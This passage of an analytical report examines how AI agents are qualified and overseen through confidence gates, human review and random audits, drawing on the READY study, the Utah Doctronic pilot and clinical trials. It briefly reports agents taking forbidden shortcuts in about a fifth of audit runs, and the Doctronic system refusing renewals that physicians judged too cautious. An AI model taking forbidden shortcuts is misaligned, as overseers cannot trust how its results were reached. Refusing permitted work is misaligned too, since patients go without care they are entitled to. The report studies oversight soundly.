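2. Run every system on every case, and record the verdict and the confidence it states.
3. On 375 randomly chosen cases, find the threshold that sends the fewest cases to review while keeping estimated reliability at 81% or more. The extra five points are a safety margin.
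4. Freeze that threshold.
5. Apply it to the other 375 cases and calculate a 95% lower confidence bound on reliability. The system qualifies if the bound is at least 76%.

The researchers assigned every review the same cost, so the threshold with the fewest reviews is also the cheapest. They could test every threshold on the same saved runs because the gate acts only after the agent has finished. If people could step in during an audit, they would change what the agent did next, so testing each rule for stepping in would require new runs.

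No reviewers took part. The study assumes that they would get 90% of their cases right.

### Which systems qualified

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at 76%. The table shows eight of the 16. Accuracy and AUROC come from the tuning half, and the other columns from the held-out half.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
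| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (fails) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.65 | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |

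Across all 16 systems, discrimination (AUROC) ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12). A buyer therefore can't use an accuracy ranking to predict how well a gate will work.

The study's main example compares Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Their accuracy differs by 0.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review to meet the same target. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet 5's better discrimination. That is probably the main reason, because they set both thresholds on the tuning half, where the two systems were almost equally accurate.

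The two models' accuracy differed more on the held-out half. The study's breakdown by verdict implies that Sonnet 5 alone got 75.2% of those cases right and GPT-5.4 got 69.3%. The researchers had picked these models because their accuracy was similar on the tuning half, and some of that similarity was luck. Over all 750 cases the gap is nearly three points, so an ordinary benchmark score would have been somewhat more informative than the example suggests.

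The results for GLM-5.2 show why the held-out half matters. The model tied for the highest accuracy during tuning, so its threshold sent only 41 of 375 cases to review. On the held-out cases, its accuracy without review fell to about 71.5%. The estimate for the model and reviewers together was still just above the target, but the lower bound was 3.5 points below the target. Even with perfect reviewers, the system would not have qualified, because they would have seen too few cases.

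Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only when every case went to human review, because it stated just five different confidence values over the whole study and none gave a threshold that met the tuning requirement. Coarse scores also explain why Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review on 61.9% of cases, while MiniMax M3, with the same accuracy and worse discrimination, needed it on only 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required.

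The researchers repeated the procedure for 31 targets, which gave 496 combinations of system and target. With the five-point margin, 95% of the combinations qualified, compared with only 46% without it. A threshold that only just meets the target on the tuning cases is unlikely to pass a lower-bound test on new ones. But the margin works by sending more cases to review, and the 95% includes arrangements that send every case.

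### Recomputing one row

The published percentages are enough to rebuild the result for Sonnet 5. It accepted 264 of the 375 held-out cases and got 221 of them right, or 83.7%. The other 111 went to review, where the assumed success rate of 90% gives 99.9 correct cases. Estimated reliability is:

(221 + 99.9) / 375 = 0.856

The lower bound allows for luck among the accepted cases. With 221 right out of 264, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% lower bound of 79.5%, which is equivalent to 209.9 correct cases:

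(209.9 + 99.9) / 375 = 0.826

This is above 0.76, so Sonnet 5 qualifies. The same figures give the weakest reviewers it could have and still qualify:

(0.76 × 375 − 209.9) / 111 = 0.677

Sonnet 5 would therefore pass even if reviewers got only 68% of their cases right. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass only if they got at least 89% right, so it would fail if their accuracy were more than one percentage point below the assumed 90%.

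### How firm the lower bounds are

The method Chatrath and colleagues set out calls for a bound on the reliability of the whole arrangement, which allows for chance both in how many cases the gate accepts and in how many accepted answers are right. But the bound they used in this calculation treats the 264 accepted cases as fixed and allows only for chance in how many of those answers are right.

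The shortcut has little effect here. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which passed by the smallest margin, accounting for both sources of chance variation would lower the bound by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The effect would be larger if reviewers were far more accurate than the accepted answers.

The choice of formula can matter more. Hoeffding's bound, a simple formula that is valid for the average the method describes, subtracts 6.3 points from every estimate in a test of 375 cases. Under that bound, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax M3 would also fail. Hoeffding's bound is cautious and better formulas exist, but a pass that depends on the choice of formula is weak. An organization should state which formula it will use before it sees the results.

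The bounds also treat the 375 cases as independent, although they come from only 25 scenarios. A system that misreads the rule for one scenario may get most of that scenario's cases wrong. If results within a scenario had a correlation of just 0.05, the 375 held-out cases, at about 15 per scenario, would provide only as much information as about 220 independent ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna would again fall short. The READY method calls for evaluators to account for this kind of grouping when cases share a patient or a site, and the same should apply when cases share a scenario.

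### What the 90% assumption hides

In the company's announcement, *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu list as a finding that "Reliability tops out at the human reviewer's own accuracy." This is true of their results but isn't a general rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the whole system was more accurate than its reviewers because the answers it accepted were right even more often. In READY, no system's accepted answers were right 90% of the time at any threshold the researchers could measure, so overall reliability couldn't exceed the 90% accuracy they assumed for reviewers.

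The results depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the reviewers. With reviewers at 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rises from 53% to 76%, and no arrangement that automates anything can qualify above 77.5%. With perfect reviewers, the average share falls from 53% to 39%. The study doesn't establish which accuracy is realistic, so a hospital would have to measure its own reviewers on the cases its gate sends them.

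A target of 76% is low for serious uses because it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. It would be enough only for the lowest tier of the UK government's scheme. Raising the target soon removes the benefit of automation, since at 85% every system sends more than 90% of its cases to review. Even among the half of cases where each system was most confident, the best systems were right only 83.7% of the time. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the study and may do better, but a test on 375 cases could not support a claim of accuracy above 99.2%, even if they made no errors.

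The procedure also leaves out the cost of errors. It counts only the cost of running the agent and reviewing cases, and relies on the target to limit mistakes. Under the study's assumption, people who reviewed every case would be right 90% of the time. Compared with full human review, the Sonnet 5 arrangement would save 704 reviews and add about 44 wrong verdicts over 1,000 audits. At the earlier prices of $20 for a review and $1,000 for an error, the hospital would save about $14,000 and lose about $44,000. READY finds the cheapest way to reach a target, so an organization that sets the target too low will lose more money to errors than it saves on reviews.

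### What counts as success

The results also depend on how strictly the evaluators define success. They checked whether each agent had taken a forbidden shortcut and found that it had in 21.9% of the 12,000 runs. Some of those runs still reached the right verdict. Counting them as failures raised the average review rate from 53% to 70%, and raised the rate for two Gemini Flash models from about 38% to 100%.

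The difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 shrinks under this stricter definition, with review rates of 41.6% and 46.9%. The paper's text says that the pair becomes undeployable, but its results table shows both systems qualifying. The stricter definition is better for an audit that someone may later challenge, because a hospital can't defend a correct verdict reached by an invalid method.

A single success rate can also hide differences between kinds of answer. Across all systems, "yes" verdicts were right 85.6% of the time and "no" verdicts only 65.7%, although the average stated confidence was 89% for both. A gate with one confidence threshold doesn't account for this difference. If the audit is looking for harm to patients, accepting a wrong "no" means that a case that needs human review doesn't get it.

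The researchers also tried a cruder gate that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review, regardless of its confidence. It needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time.

Publishing that result counts in the study's favor, because Scale AI sells evaluation and gains if customers conclude that ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough. The company plans READY benchmarks for more industries. Scale Labs, its research arm, advises healthcare organizations to test models on their own workflows, which is sound advice regardless of the company's commercial interest. But the study is a demonstration on one workflow by the people who designed the method, and nobody has yet reported whether a system that qualified this way met its target in use.

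### Routing support tickets by cost

An organization that can assign a cost to its mistakes may not need a reliability target to choose a threshold. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on 47,837 IT help desk requests, each belonging to one of eight categories. Routing a ticket correctly without human help costs nothing, sending it to a person costs 1 unit, and routing it wrongly costs 5. Under Chow's rule, the system should therefore route a ticket automatically only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

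The main result comes from a conventional classifier based on word frequencies. Gupta chose its threshold on 4,784 tickets and tested it once on 9,567 others.

| Threshold | Routed automatically | Right among those | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (route everything) | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 (chosen) | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
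| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The chosen threshold cut costs by 38%. It is well below the theoretical 0.80 because the classifier was underconfident. The table implies that the classifier was right about 85% of the time on tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, so routing them was worthwhile. Using 0.80 would have cost 18% more per ticket, which is a good reason to choose the threshold on real cases.

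The language models did much worse. Gupta tested four small or older models, each with and without examples in the prompt, on 1,000 of the test tickets. The best got 47.7% right, against 87.9% for the strongest conventional system. After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups never reached 80% confidence, so all their tickets went to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly. GPT-4o mini with examples had given 100% confidence on every ticket while getting 45.9% right. Because its confidence never varied, recalibration could only give every ticket the same new score, which couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

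The comparison was uneven because the conventional systems learned from 33,486 labeled tickets, while the language models saw only the category names and at most 24 examples. They were given no definitions, and nobody could guess from the name alone what one company files under "Miscellaneous". The study is therefore poor evidence of what language models can do, but it is a good example of a test that reached the right decision for the set-ups it tested. Gupta also assumes that people always route tickets correctly, and presents the costs as illustrations that each organization should replace with its own.

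### Rare cases and the price of review

A gate can perform well on average but fail on the few cases that matter most. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal measured this in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (July 2026) on 15 datasets, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. They used conventional classifiers on tables of numbers, not language models, but the statistical problem is the same.

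Their method gives each case a list of plausible labels and sends the case to a person unless the list has exactly one label. When calibrated on all cases together, the lists should contain the right label 90% of the time. For the rare class, such as trucks about to fail, they contained it only 30.5% of the time on average, but the lists for common cases contained it often enough to offset this. When the researchers calibrated each class separately, the figure for the rare class rose to 92.2%.

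The same thing could happen in a READY-style test. Only 14 of READY's 375 held-out cases had "medically ambiguous" as the correct verdict, so a system could get all of them wrong and lose less than four percentage points of accuracy. As with the dialysis patients earlier, a hospital that worries about such cases needs a separate test for them.

Singh and colleagues also derive the most that a review can cost before it stops being worthwhile:

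highest worthwhile review cost = (cost of errors without reviews − cost of errors with reviews) / share of cases reviewed

If reviewing 30% of cases cuts the average cost of errors from $50 to $20 per case, each review is worth up to $100 ($30 saved per case, divided by 0.3 reviews per case). In one reported analysis, the most a review was worth rose from 0.82 to 4.35 units as the cost of missing a rare case rose from 5 to 50, and review still produced savings as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

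The paper's cost figures need care because it gives two different costs for using a well-chosen threshold with no reviewers. The text puts the cost at 0.510 per case and reports that the gate saves 38.6% by comparison, but the results table puts it at 0.340. The price of a review can't explain the difference, because this option has no reviews. The finding about rare cases doesn't depend on these figures and is much more secure.

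If cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the queue grows without limit. Suppose a hospital runs 200 audits a day and each reviewer can handle 15. With the Sonnet 5 gate, about 59 cases a day would need review, which would keep four reviewers busy almost all the time. The GPT-5.4 gate would send about 78 cases to review, which would require six reviewers. A hospital that staffed for the average would still fall behind on busy days and might be tempted to lower the threshold to clear the backlog, which would void the qualification.

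### When a system must qualify again

A qualification applies to one model, with its tools, prompt, threshold and reviewers, on one population of cases. Chatrath and colleagues classify later changes by how much of the old evidence still applies.

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| The target, the assumed reviewer success rate or the cost of a review | Recalculate from the saved runs |
| The definition of success, or the way evaluators mark it | Mark the saved runs again if they contain the necessary evidence; otherwise run the cases again |
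| The model, its agent software, its tools or its access to data | Run the cases again and repeat the qualification |
| The kinds of case the system handles | Collect cases from the new population, run them and repeat the qualification |

The first row should be stricter. Recalculating often produces a new threshold, and the researchers' rule requires fresh held-out cases whenever the threshold changes after someone has seen the held-out results. A hospital that misses an 80% target can't lower the target to 76%, pick a new threshold and count the same 375 cases as a second test. Recalculating is fine if only the assumed reviewer success rate changes and the threshold stays the same.

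Gupta's experiments suggest that small technical changes belong in the third row, because their effects are hard to predict from a description of the change. A stricter prompt combined with a higher limit on output length raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 24.5% to 32.0% when the prompt included examples, but lowered it from 34.5% to 25.0% when it didn't. Using a model from the same family through a different hosting company raised accuracy with examples from 25.5% to 40.9%, while a Qwen model's accuracy barely changed.

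Gupta accessed GPT-4o mini through a name that points to whichever version OpenAI currently serves, so the model could change without notice. The name used for Claude Haiku 4.5 included a date and referred to one fixed version. A hospital should insist on a name that refers to a fixed version, and should consider the qualification ended when the supplier retires that version.

Changes in the cases are harder to notice because no one announces them. Chatrath and colleagues leave open how to monitor a system in use and what should trigger a new test. A hospital could start by tracking the share of cases its gate sends to review, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If that share rose from 30% to 40% over a month, either the patients or the model would have changed, and the old lower bound could no longer be relied on. A steady share is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed,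 since a model can make more errors without becoming less confident.

Each new qualification also uses up labeled cases. If a clinician needs half an hour to establish the right answer to one audit, 375 fresh cases take almost 190 hours. A hospital that expects its supplier to replace the model twice a year should budget for that work before it signs the contract, and keep a reserve of labeled cases that neither its engineers nor the supplier has seen.

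## Human reviewers and systems in use

The READY study assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. For a per-case gate, how often they notice that the model is wrong matters more. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which outputs contain errors, and the results are mostly discouraging. Records from systems in use cover many more cases, but usually nobody knows how many of the outputs were wrong.

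### Physicians given wrong advice

In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group given erroneous advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given normal advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

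This average understates the effect of a wrong answer, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If that advice helped both groups equally, the loss on each case with an error averaged 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

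In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also let readers separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

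| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Total | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Correct answers from CORA greatly improved the physicians' accuracy, and wrong ones greatly reduced it. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, more often than the physicians using it.

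At the same rates, a per-case gate would be almost useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model got 221 of the 300 reviewed cases right. Reviewers who performed like these physicians would get about 225 right, raising the whole system's accuracy from 90% without review to 90.4%.

Reviewers in practice could do considerably better than the physicians in this study, who were answering test questions and couldn't examine a patient or look anything up in a record. The study also wasn't randomized. But other trials have also found that adding a physician doesn't reliably improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes one in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis, but physicians and AI together were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

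Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Reviewers could develop the same trust in ordinary use of a language model that is usually right, so they may become less careful as models improve.

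### Showing reviewers a confidence score

A confidence score might help reviewers choose which answers to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

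The result is encouraging, but the physicians saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show how much the case ratings helped. The ratings also came from three models of different families, not from ChatGPT. A model's stated confidence in its own answer may be much less useful. In the READY study, such scores separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, and a green light on a wrong answer could do harm.

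In the dermatology study, when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise, so it was reasonable to trust an answer that a citation seemed to support. But when CORA was wrong and a physician thought a citation supported it, the physician gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 when the physician saw no support. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been to harder questions.

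Explanations don't necessarily protect clinicians from being misled by AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

A cautious design would use the score to select cases for review but hide both the score and the model's answer until the reviewer had recorded a judgment. Reviewers could still change a right answer to a wrong one, as the dermatology study shows, but the organization would have a record of how often they did so and could use it to estimate whether review was helping.

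### Members of the public using chatbots

When a chatbot gives medical advice directly to the public, the only reviewer is the person who asked. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home. Each person read a description of a medical problem, then named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each group gave 600 responses.

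Given the full description, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

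Much of the loss came before the chatbots gave any advice. In about a third of the conversations, they mentioned no relevant condition, often because users had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion from those they received. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

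Neither of the two tests without human participants predicted these problems. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots, and simulated users run by a language model did better than real people. All three chatbots are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a developer would need to test them with people to find out.

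### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Its AI Consult system reads the officer's notes during a visit and raises a red alert if they seem wrong or harmful. This reverses the usual gate, because the model checks the person. The officer can ignore the advice.

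OpenAI and Penda published the first large study in July 2025. It covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) projected that the assistant would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. All the clinicians surveyed said the assistant improved their care.

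Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later measured patient outcomes in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant, which used GPT-4o. Over 14 days, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the result favored the assistant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant to one more.

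The assistant improved the written record, with experts more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as good in the assisted group. The two studies don't contradict each other, since many patients recover despite an error and others get worse despite good care. But a hospital can't assume that fewer errors in the notes will make its patients healthier.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem here than accepting bad advice. People in an experiment may pay more attention to a model than busy staff do, so a hospital should measure both kinds of mistake.

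None of the 4,693 patients had a serious harm attributed to the assistant. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper bound of about one such harm per 1,560 patients. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events could require more than 100,000 patients.

### Utah's staged removal of review

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start new treatments or renew controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other drugs, then either approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician. Physicians gradually review less of the system's work under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial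 Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the system must reach to move on. The public therefore cannot see what result would be good enough, even though the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that the state must approve the benchmarks in each pilot and publishes them to show the public the standard.

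The state could easily write a numerical rule for starting phase 2. For example, if it could tolerate one seriously wrong renewal in 200, it could require about 600 reviewed renewals with no serious error. The planned 250 patients would not provide enough renewals if each had only one.

The pilot was still in phase 1 in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious.

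The 97% agreement rate is probably too favorable. A second physician checked only the disputed approvals, so second opinions could only raise the rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, both the AI and the physician could miss it.

The patient's health record could reveal such an omission. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discussed whether to require access to it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the state's medical board, lists better requirements for health records and outside validation of the data among its improvements to the pilot. It also reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't help if the physicians and the AI are all missing the same information.

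Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That might be sensible given how often it was too cautious, but the phase 1 results would not apply to the changed gate.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of renewals in phase 2, but the agreement requires a review of every renewal. Finding no errors in 1,000 renewals would support a claim that the error rate is at most 0.3%, while finding none in a sample of 100 would support only a claim that it is at most 3%.

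In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue phase 1, but it doesn't justify removing the review later. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

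Utah has continued to expand the program. By October, it had pilots with four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). It was also bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

On November 24, Utah published a draft law that would define "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician assessing the output for a particular patient before that patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Checking renewals after they had gone to the pharmacy, as in phase 2, would not count. The definition is clearer than the general duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act, but a review could meet it even if the clinician missed errors.

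### Customer service at Klarna

Outside medicine, companies often publish how much work a system does but not how often it is wrong. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. Customers could ask for a person instead. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

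Both measures could miss a wrong answer. A customer who wrongly believed a refund was impossible might give a good rating and never ask again. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive said focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. His comment was about overall quality, so it doesn't supply the missing error rate.

| System | Who decides which cases a person handles | Who reported the results | Important gap |
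|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's assistant | A clinical officer handles every case | Outside researchers and Penda staff | How often the assistant missed a mistake |
| Doctronic in Utah | The AI, although physicians review everything in phase 1 | Doctronic, through the state | Errors caused by information the AI didn't collect |
| Klarna's assistant | The customer can ask for a person | Klarna | The share of answers that were wrong |

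### Errors that passed review

Software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, is much older than language models. Clinicians are supposed to check its readings, but this review can fail in routine care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

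In 2025, the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte charged a government department about A$440,000 for a report on how the welfare system enforces its rules. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed the errors after the department had published the report. Deloitte refunded part of the fee, and a corrected version disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, a language model.

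Checking whether each reference in the Deloitte report existed would have been fairly easy. Many other errors, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis or a drug missing from a long summary, are much harder to find. The Deloitte case became public because anyone could read the report, but outsiders can't read patient records or bank customers' conversations.

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient harmed by an unsuitable prescription renewal might blame the illness and never report the harm. Operators also have little reason to look for errors that nobody has complained about, especially if the results could end a pilot or lose them a customer.

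### Random audits of accepted cases

The most direct remedy is to recheck a random sample of the cases the gate accepted. Auditors should be independent of the operator and work out the right answer from the original records before they see the model's. If they see the model's answer first, they may miss errors for the same reasons reviewers do.

Suppose a gate accepts 10,000 cases in a month, and staff and customers report five errors. Auditors check 300 accepted cases at random and find six errors, or 2%. This suggests about 200 errors in all 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 430. Even the low end is 14 times the number reported. At ten minutes per case, the audit would take 50 hours.

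If the auditors saw the model's answers first and caught only a third of its errors, the six they found would mean the sample contained about 18, an error rate of 6%. An organization could therefore badly underestimate its error rate even with a random sample.

A fixed percentage, such as the 5–10% in Utah's third phase, is a poor way to set the size of an audit. When there are many cases, an audit's precision depends almost entirely on the number checked, not the percentage. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% audit would cover 50. If one renewal in 100 was wrong, the audit would have a 61% chance of finding no errors that month.

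Rare errors take much longer to find. With 300 audited cases a month, the chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases is 26% in any one month, rising to 97% over a year if the system and its cases stay the same. Serious but rare errors therefore need safeguards besides the audit, such as the hospital's dose-checking program.

An organization can check more of the cases where it expects errors, such as those just above the confidence threshold. It then has to weight the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 accepted cases are close to the threshold. Auditors check 150 of these and find nine errors, then check 150 of the other 9,000 and find one. The estimated error rate for all accepted cases is:

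0.10 × 9/150 + 0.90 × 1/150 = 1.2%

Simply dividing ten errors by 300 cases would give 3.3%, almost three times too high.

An organization can test its reviewers by placing known wrong outputs in the review queue, as the trials did, with a safeguard that stops those outputs from reaching anyone else. This measures how well reviewers handle the cases sent to them, which audits of accepted cases don't. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 66% to 90%. The test also needs correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.
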